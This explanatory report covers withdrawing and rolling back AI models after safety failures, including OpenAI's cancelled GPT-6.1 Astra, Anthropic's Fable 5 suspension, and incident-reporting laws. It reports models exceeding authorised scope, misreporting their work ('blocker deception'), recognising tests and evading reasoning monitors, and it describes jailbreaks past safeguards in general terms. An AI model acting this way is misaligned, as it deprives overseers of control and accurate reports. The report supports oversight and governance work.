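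Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained in Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within the scope its user had authorised, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, called the combination potentially dangerous. If the retailer's assistant paid an $80 refund against a $50 limit and reported it correctly, staff could catch the mistake that afternoon, but if it reported a $50 refund, they might not find out until somebody checked the bank statement.

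OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that gave models difficult or impossible tasks and measured whether they went beyond the authorised target. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. If OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 the same test, even a small failure rate would have been a regression. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford noted that the company had not publicly explained what its two measures meant. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, added that the information released so far didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell at the time whether GPT-6.1 had narrowly or badly missed the standard set by GPT-6 Astra.

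Shortly before the decision, OpenAI had updated some of its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as intended. It noted the change in GPT-6 Astra's system card on September 22 and added the model's results on the new versions. After such a change, a developer needs to run the old model again, because a lower score for the new model might otherwise only mean that the test had become harder.

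Users lost nothing they already had, because GPT-6 Astra stayed in service, as did the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which OpenAI had released the week before. The day after the announcement, OpenAI documented a new product that ran on GPT-6 Astra, always-on agents called dots. The decision also did not end the whole 6.1 series. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on October 26, reports tests of whether GPT-6.1 Terra respects warnings and avoids deceiving users.

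The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviewed the safety results that OpenAI published with it. The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". This regression is close to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI evidently doesn't require a new model to match the old one on every test, and the difference between the two cases must have been the size or seriousness of the regressions.

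Other results make it harder to know how much a pass shows. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than its predecessor did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests. Mowshowitz thought that GPT-6 Astra was already "pretty misaligned". He expects such tests to become more misleading over time, so he thinks similar scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground.

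SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a fault that OpenAI fixed between two rounds of testing. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, received access on October 26 and tested whether the model would help someone evade the screening meant to stop people from obtaining dangerous biological material. With the separate biology classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated release candidates on November 6. After OpenAI's changes, an updated variant refused every request in the test. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault was in one layer of protection.

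Refusing every request in the same test is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the behaviour SecureBio had found, but weaker evidence about requests the test didn't include. Barez made the same point about GPT-6.1, arguing that training a model to do better on the test that exposed a problem does not necessarily fix the cause, and that the developer needs evidence that the improvement holds elsewhere. He and Jackson also argued that a company shouldn't make such decisions alone.

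### Medical devices and criteria fixed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles updates to medical devices more strictly. When a manufacturer applies for approval, it can include a predetermined change control plan, an option Congress authorised in 2022. The plan describes the planned changes, their likely benefits and risks, and the procedure for developing and testing them, including acceptance criteria. If the FDA authorises the plan and an update meets the criteria, the manufacturer can release the update without a new application. If the update fails, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan, and the authorised version stays in use.

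Suppose a program looks for strokes on brain scans, and its plan lets the manufacturer retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. On test images kept out of training, the update must detect at least 95% of strokes and raise a false alarm on no more than 10% of healthy scans. If it detects 97% of strokes but raises false alarms on 13% of healthy scans, it fails. Even if this is a good trade-off, the manufacturer can't change the limit after seeing the result. It has to improve the update or ask the FDA for a separate approval.

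Similarly, under the AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after its release do not count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them in the original assessment.

The method suits a program with one measurable task better than a general-purpose model that people use for thousands of things. Nobody could write a complete list of acceptable changes for such a model, and fixed criteria would miss unforeseen failures. A deployer has an easier job because it knows what it uses the model for. Before testing an update, the retailer could adopt the limits it uses for replacement targets, such as the 8% cap on negative flips, and add that the new model must never exceed the refund limit. It should also decide who may make an exception and require that person to write down the reason.

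### A decision sequence for a failed test

Before rolling back, an operator needs to know how the fallback model performs on the test that the deployed model failed. For example, an operator might allow a model to exceed its permissions in at most 5 of 1,000 test tasks.

| Failures by the current model | Failures by the new model | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | Both pass, but the new model is worse. Release it only if its benefits justify the decline. |
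| 2 | 9 | Keep the current model. |
| 8 | 6 | Both fail. Restrict the current model now. The new one may be a better stopgap, with the same restrictions. |
| Not tested | 6 | Test the current model before treating it as the safe choice. |

In the third row, withholding the new model leaves customers with a worse one. This mistake is easy to make because withholding feels cautious. The rest of the response depends on how widely people already use the model that failed.

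If the model fails **before release**:

1. Hold the release and leave the current model in service, with restrictions if it fails the same test.
2. Decide whether staff may still use the failed model. A model that exceeds its permissions can do damage inside the company too, so it may need to lose its tools.
3. Find the cause, repair it, and test the model again on cases that played no part in the repair.
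4. If it still fails, abandon the version.

If it fails **during rollout**:

1. Stop adding users.
2. Return existing users to the old version while its servers are still running, provided that it passes the failed test.
3. Check what the new version did while it was live, including payments, messages and anything it stored in memory.
4. Treat the new version as unreleased, and start again with the first list.

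If it fails **after wide adoption**:

1. If serious harm is possible now, take the narrowest step that is sure to stop it, even before the analysis is complete.
2. Test the service again with that restriction in place. If it passes, keep it running and set a date to review the restriction.
3. If it doesn't pass, move customers to a replacement target that does. Where a sudden change could itself hurt someone, as in a hospital, agree on a supervised transition.
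4. If no model passes, use ordinary software or people, and shut down whatever they can't take over.
5. Bring the model back only when it meets the criteria that it failed. If the operator decides that the criteria were wrong, it should change them openly, with reasons, before it runs the test again.

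## Who can order a model out of service, and on what evidence?

A deployer can stop its own use of a model, a developer can withdraw the model for every customer, and a government may be able to order the developer to do so. Any of them may have to act before anyone has finished testing the model, so a company should settle in advance who may decide and what evidence they need.

### Assigning authority inside a company

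O'Brien and colleagues set out what a developer should weigh when dividing this authority, but they don't recommend one division. Automatic triggers suit cases where a person would be too slow, because stopping the model comes too late once a user has received instructions for making a pathogen or an intruder has copied the model weights. Nuclear reactors have automatic shutdown systems for a similar reason. But an automatic trigger responds only to what its designers thought to measure, so staff also need the power to act when no alarm has gone off.

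The retailer could have its software switch off instant refunds whenever payments pass $2,000 in an hour, and leave staff to judge vaguer problems, such as a run of complaints about the assistant's tone. Automating only a narrow step makes sense because a false alarm in the busy days after Christmas would then stop instant refunds but leave the rest of the assistant running.

A company can give the power to stop a service to one person or to many. Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker on a production line call a halt, and Amazon lets customer-support agents pull a product from sale after reports of defects. Suppose three supervisors each have an even chance of noticing a real fault in the retailer's assistant, and judge independently. The retailer catches the fault 87.5% of the time if any of them can stop the assistant alone, but only 12.5% of the time if all three must agree. Sharing the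 power widely also leads to more false alarms. If 20 employees can each stop the service, and each has a 1% chance of doing so wrongly in a given month, the retailer should expect a needless stop in about 18% of months.

Restarting is often harder than stopping. In the COVID-19 vaccine trials, the company or an independent safety board could pause a trial when a participant fell ill, but AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials. Requiring such approval guards against restarting too soon, but it also makes every false alarm last longer. The retailer already lets the engineer on call switch models without asking. Approval from one more person, the head of customer-service systems, seems like enough for switching back.

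A threshold can bind the people on duty or only advise them. For catastrophic risks, O'Brien and colleagues want the response to be as reliable as possible. They suggest building it into software where feasible, and otherwise backing it with public commitments or penalties. A binding threshold protects an engineer from pressure by a manager worried about revenue, but it works only with a measurement that leaves little room for argument, such as a count of wrong refunds.

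xAI has chosen discretion. Under xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since June 30, "risk owners" watch for incidents through internal alerts, reports from staff and users, and public comments on X. The company then lists these steps:

1. If someone is actively using its systems in the incident, xAI may revoke the accounts involved.
2. If leaving a system running would "materially and unjustifiably" increase the likelihood of a risk, xAI may shut it down completely until it has a more targeted response.
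3. Once the incident is over, xAI may carry out a post-mortem.
4. Where the law requires a report, xAI will send one to the authorities by the deadline.

xAI commits itself only to the fourth step, which the law already requires. The steps don't specify who decides on a shutdown or how large an increase in risk would justify one.

### The expected-cost rule

A simple rule for acting on incomplete evidence is to roll back when:

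*probability of a real fault × harm that the rollback would avoid > cost of the interruption*

Suppose that on a Friday evening the retailer's engineer notices a few customers who seem to have received the same refund twice. If the fault is real, it will cost the retailer about $40,000 by Monday morning. Duplicate payments account for $30,000 of this, and the other $10,000 is refunds that the assistant wrongly promises and the retailer decides to honour. Rolling back to the March version with refunds off would avoid the whole loss but cost $12,000 in overtime and lost sales. The rollback is therefore worthwhile if the probability that the fault is real is above $12,000 ÷ $40,000, or 30%. If the engineer thinks the probability is 40%, the rollback avoids an expected loss of $16,000, which is more than it costs. At 20% it avoids only $8,000, and the engineer should leave the model running.

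Passing this test doesn't make rollback the best response. The engineer could instead keep the current model and switch off refunds, which would stop the payments but not the false promises.

| Response | Cost of interruption | Harm avoided if the fault is real | Break-even probability | Expected gain at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch refunds off | $3,000 | $30,000 | 10% | $9,000 |
| Roll back, with refunds off | $12,000 | $40,000 | 30% | $4,000 |

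The rollback costs $9,000 more and avoids $10,000 more in losses, so it is the better choice only if the engineer is over 90% sure. Reading the payment log first may be better still. If the losses build up evenly over 60 hours, an hour of checking has an expected cost of about $270 and a 60% chance of sparing the retailer a needless interruption.

The rule requires a probability, and often nobody has a good estimate. The engineer may think anything from 5% to 60% is reasonable, a range that supports either decision. The break-even figure helps a little, because it is easier to judge whether the chance is above 10% than to put a number on it. This method stops working for rare disasters. If a misused model could do $100 billion of damage and an interruption costs $50 million, the break-even probability is 1 in 2,000. For an event that has never happened, I doubt anyone can reliably tell 1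 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000.

The rule also treats a dollar of interruption and a dollar of harm as equal, even when the harm is irreversible. The retailer can end an interruption tomorrow, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger. When the harm is irreversible but the interruption isn't, the operator should act at a lower probability than the rule suggests. Sometimes the interruption itself does irreversible harm. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in certain industries a shutdown could cause deaths.

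The rule also adds up costs that fall on different people. Suppose the assistant is disclosing addresses, which would do customers $40,000 of harm, and the retailer expects to pay $5,000 of that in compensation. If the retailer counts only its own money, it will never accept a $12,000 interruption, even if it is certain of the fault. A government, by contrast, can order a shutdown without paying for the interruption, so it may act on weak evidence.

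### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. The government knew about the release beforehand. A source close to the company said that officials had not objected (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

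On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a report that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called that night or the next morning. The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday, June 12. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. They also disagreed about whether anyone could reach the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported an official's claim that Anthropic had said he was at a wellness retreat. A source close to the company denied this and said its executives were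 in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to name a deputy for such situations.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The order did not restrict Americans' access, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so the company suspended both models for everyone.

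Amazon's cloud service announced at 9:26 p.m. that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models in all regions, according to a copy of the notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Willison had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. It got its last reply shortly before 9:58 p.m., and a minute later an error message from Anthropic directed him to Opus 4.8. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its programming assistant, and listed Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 among the models that still worked. Vercel, which routes requests to many companies' models, told customers it didn't know "if or when" the model would return (Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*). The State of AI reported that paying business customers lost access at the same moment as free users and that no contract protected them.

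Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for every tool that might call either model, including indirectly through an alias or an automatic routing rule. It also advised them to check their contracts and data rules before switching, and to record when access ended and which model took over. The data rules differed between models in Copilot, where Anthropic kept Fable 5 users' prompts and answers for up to 30 days for safety checks but kept nothing from users of its other models. A company that fell back to Opus 4.8 therefore got stricter privacy terms, and had to accept the looser ones again if it returned to Fable 5.

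Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore it to a set of US organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government evidently gave more weight to knowing who the users were than to the strength of the safeguards. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on July 1, 19 days after the order. The cloud services followed quickly, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed the model was working on Amazon's service the same day.

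Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases and passed those requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints from users within days.

### The dispute over the evidence

In his letter, Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Officials said the bypass proved that the safeguards didn't hold, and Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior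 White House official called the controls "a last resort" (IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, and denied refusing to fix anything. It then gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5. All eight models that Anthropic tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one piece of exploit code in the report.

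Nobody seems to have disputed that Amazon's researchers got the answers in their report. The argument was about the harm avoided, as the expected-cost rule uses that term. Removing Fable 5 prevents almost nothing if attackers can get the same help from eight other models, but removing both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could prevent a great deal if the bypass opened abilities that only those two had.

Most of the outside experts who spoke publicly agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and concluded that the researchers had got the model to do routine defensive work, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Anthropic brought her in and gave her the report, so her opinion is not fully independent. Alex Stamos, formerly head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter against the order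 that nearly 150 security leaders signed (Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026)). The signatories worried that developers would remove abilities defenders need. Moussouris predicted that any fix would make the model less useful for defence, and the new classifier's false positives partly support her prediction.

There was still some reason for concern. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the UK AI Security Institute had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within hours for single replies, and within days for longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Anthropic's comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers demonstrated, and someone more persistent might have got further with the same technique. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to its strongest models, and that government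 testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

On the published evidence, Anthropic has the better case about this bypass. The government also gave reasons that called for different remedies. A new classifier can fix a bypass, but an official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, and Anthropic had no control over that work. Anthropic had already made a first comparison with other models by the evening of the order. A government laboratory could probably have repeated it within days, and a short pause to do so would have disrupted customers much less than 19 days without the model.

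### The legal basis for the order

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence. Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the authority plausible but noted that nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before. The law clearly covers sending the model weights abroad, but it is much less clear whether it covers answering a foreigner's typed question, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence users from particular countries, yet applied to foreign nationals from every country. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23, a week before the government lifted it.

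At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, said that the government had based the order on its own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reported that he also said such letters don't need the review by other departments that licence applications do. A small number of officials can therefore take a model away from customers worldwide without publishing a threshold or their evidence. The Wall Street Journal reported that President Trump approved this decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has tools to limit a model's spread. The retailer should plan for losing a hosted model within hours, whatever the terms of its contract.

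### Anthropic's proposed severity scale

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
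- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The sum of the scores gives a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level if the sum understates the danger, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

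Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else would have scored high. Every security scanner now detects it, so the same answer would get CJS-0 today.

The bypass in Amazon's report would probably also get CJS-0 on Anthropic's account, but it would score much higher on the government's. The scale would have narrowed the dispute, though not ended it, to a question that both sides could test by giving other models the same tasks. However, adding up the scores can understate the danger, because a secret technique that takes great skill and works on only one target scores low on three of the four criteria, even if it would help an expert attack a power grid. Reviewers would have to notice such cases and raise the level themselves.

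CNAS proposed a similar test a few days earlier. It also considers what the jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how many people could obtain it, but its fourth criterion is whether the jailbreak works only for a single reply or also for long tasks the model carries out alone. The more important difference is that CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and assess the result, so that developers wouldn't grade their own products.

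Anthropic published its scale in early July, and *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on it on July 3. Anthropic still calls it an early draft, and there is no clear sign that another company or a government has formally adopted it. The company has also opened a channel where researchers can report jailbreaks of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (AI Frontiers) praised the channel as unusually open but criticised it for covering only cybersecurity.

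A severity level also has to lead to a decision. Anthropic has promised to start deploying countermeasures immediately for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is already using to cripple banks or power grids. CNAS lists a wider range of responses, from patching the jailbreak to cutting off public access, with broader safeguard repairs and restricting access to users with verified identities in between. Anthropic could not have verified users' identities in time in June.

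## Who must be told after a safety-triggered rollback?

California, New York, Illinois and the EU have all passed AI laws that require companies to report serious incidents to a named party within a set time, counted from when the company learns of the incident. Rolling back a model doesn't by itself require a report to an authority, even if millions of people use the model, and a company may have to report an incident involving a model that it leaves running.

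None of the three state laws was in force when OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025. The rollback would probably not have to be reported today either, because flattery with no known injury is not a reportable incident in any of the three states.

### What starts the clock

The rules differ on what a company must know before its reporting deadline starts to run. California's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident. New York's starts when the company determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be some time after it hears about the harm.

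Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, January 11, 2027, a developer's engineer reads logs that point strongly to a reportable incident, and investigators confirm it on Friday. Illinois allows 72 hours from when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, so the report is due at 9 a.m. on Thursday, before the investigators have finished. New York also allows 72 hours, but a developer might argue that they start on Friday, because the law joins its two starting points with "or". Counting from Monday is the safer reading, since a developer could otherwise delay its report by delaying its conclusion. California allows 15 days from when the incident is "discovered" but doesn't define the word, so the deadline is January 26 if the engineer discovered the incident and January 30 if the investigators did.

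The rollback can still matter as evidence. If the developer rolled back on Monday afternoon and logged that the model had hurt someone, it would struggle to argue that it had no reasonable belief until Friday. The log should record who knew what and when, as well as the time of the rollback.

### California's SB 53

California's law has applied since January 1, 2026, and is the only one of the three state laws already in force. It covers frontier developers, which are those that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "critical safety incident" as any of these:

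- someone accesses, modifies or exfiltrates (copies out) the weights of a frontier model without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

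A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's work on a model, or its storage, use or deployment of the model, will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
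- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful federal activity and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. It also excludes information that people can get in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic's main argument about Fable 5, that weaker models found the same software flaws, would therefore not fit this exclusion.

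Under these definitions, if a thief copied a frontier model's weights, SB 53 would not require the developer to report it to California until someone was hurt as a result. The law's whistleblower protections use a slightly broader definition, which also counts stolen or altered weights that lead only to property damage. But that definition helps determine which employees the law protects and doesn't change what the company must report.

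The developer reports a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must disclose the incident within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency.

The 24-hour rule applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. Suppose a hospital's model is about to recommend the wrong dose to hundreds of patients, but no patient has taken a wrong dose yet and the model hasn't deceived its developer. None of the four definitions fits, so neither deadline has started, but the developer should still warn the hospital.

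The report can be brief. It must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. It doesn't have to include whether the developer rolled the model back or what replaced it. Members of the public can use the same portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, so a deployer or an injured customer could also report an incident.

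Under SB 53, a large frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty, but the law sets no civil penalty if they don't report.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines a critical safety incident in the same terms as California does, so stolen or altered weights count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Some summaries are out of date. For example, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives New York a threshold of 100 people and a minimum computing cost of $100 million, but neither is in the amended definitions.

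New York differs from California mainly in its deadline. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives a frontier developer 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that telling the police within 24 hours doesn't replace the 72-hour report. California's wording is nearly identical, so a developer there should probably plan to make both reports too. A large developer in New York faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

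Illinois followed on July 6, 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same four definitions, 24-hour rule and maximum penalties as New York. The 72-hour report goes to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Most of the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), presumably including incident reporting, for which the law sets no later date. From 2028, large developers must also hire independent auditors to check their safety frameworks, which must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. An auditor might therefore find an incident that the company never reported.

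From January, a developer that has one critical safety incident may have to report mostly the same facts to four state offices on two different deadlines. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share these confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help states that receive no reports of their own, but it wouldn't remove the developer's separate reporting duties.

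### The EU's separate duties

The EU has one reporting duty for developers of the most capable general-purpose models and another for providers of high-risk systems. Only the duty for general-purpose models applies in December 2026.

**General-purpose models with systemic risk.** Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of these models to track and document serious incidents, and to report them to the EU's AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate, "without undue delay". The Code of Practice turns this phrase into deadlines for the developers that have signed it:

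- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model weights or a model copying out its own weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or for serious harm to property or the environment.

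A signatory must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Code also requires the signatory to describe what it has done or plans to do in response, so a rollback would normally appear in an EU report but wouldn't have to appear in a Californian one.

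The Code covers much more than the state laws. Under it, stolen weights can be reportable before anybody uses them to hurt someone, and serious harm to one person's mental health is enough to require a report. The state laws refer to "bodily injury", which probably excludes purely psychological harm.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the harm, or that there is a reasonable likelihood it did. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of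 the incident, but 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. In some cases the deadline can be counted from when the deployer learns of the incident, so a deployer that waits a week to tell the provider may use up half of the provider's time.

This duty also affects the rollback. Before telling the authorities, the provider may not investigate by altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Overwriting the faulty version during a hurried repair could break this rule, which is another reason to copy the prompt, settings and logs first.

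The Digital Omnibus postponed the duty to report serious incidents, along with other high-risk rules, to December 2027 and August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025 but does not seem to have issued a final version. The draft also covers how the duty overlaps with reporting under other EU laws (Latham & Watkins, 2025). The Digital Omnibus also changed who receives some of the reports. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), if one company makes both the high-risk system and the general-purpose model inside it, the AI Office supervises that system and receives serious incident reports.

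### What deployers and developers must tell each other

Once the EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems apply, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. If it can't reach the provider, it must file the provider's report itself. A deployer that suspends use because it has reason to think the system presents a risk must also inform the provider and the authority, even if no incident has occurred.

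When a provider takes corrective action on a high-risk system that may break the rules, it must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers. Of the duties in these laws, this is the closest to one triggered by a rollback. If the provider of a hiring system rolled back a version because it marked down older applicants, it would have to tell the employers using the system. If the system also presented a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider would have to tell the authorities about the problem and the correction.

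The American laws create no equivalent duties. A deployer in California doesn't have to report an incident to the developer, and a developer doesn't have to tell its customers that it has replaced a model. Customers may learn of the change indirectly, because SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A repaired model might count as substantially modified, but returning to a version that already has a report presumably wouldn't require a new one. The report also doesn't have to explain why the developer made the change.

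Deployers also modify models, for instance by fine-tuning them, so the developer may know little about what went wrong. Under a memo by New York's governor, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the developer would still be the one to report, but it could describe the limits of its knowledge when an unaffiliated company has modified the model.

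The retailer should therefore put these notices in its contract. The developer could promise to tell the retailer within a few hours when it rolls back, restricts or replaces the model behind the assistant, and to identify the version now in use. In return, the retailer could promise to pass on any report of an injury within a day, with the conversation attached, since the developer can only report incidents it knows about.

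### The duties in one table

The table covers the AI-specific duties only. "High-risk dates" means December 2, 2027 for listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products.

| Law | Who reports | Triggering event | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
| New York RAISE Act (January 1, 2027) | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief |
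| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act (January 1, 2027) | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| All three state laws | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Police, public safety agency or other appropriate authority | 24 hours from discovering the risk |
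| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk (in force) | Developer | Serious incident | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (high-risk dates) | Provider | Serious incident | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems | At most 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
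| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (high-risk dates) | Deployer | Serious incident | Provider first, then importer or distributor and authority | Immediately |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (high-risk dates) | Provider | Corrective action on a system that may break the rules | Distributors and deployers; authorities too if the system presents a risk | No fixed number of days |

### Three cases

**Harmful advice that causes an injury.** A customer asks the retailer's assistant whether she can pour bleach into a sink after using drain cleaner, and it wrongly says this is safe. The fumes put her in hospital, and the retailer rolls back to the March version.

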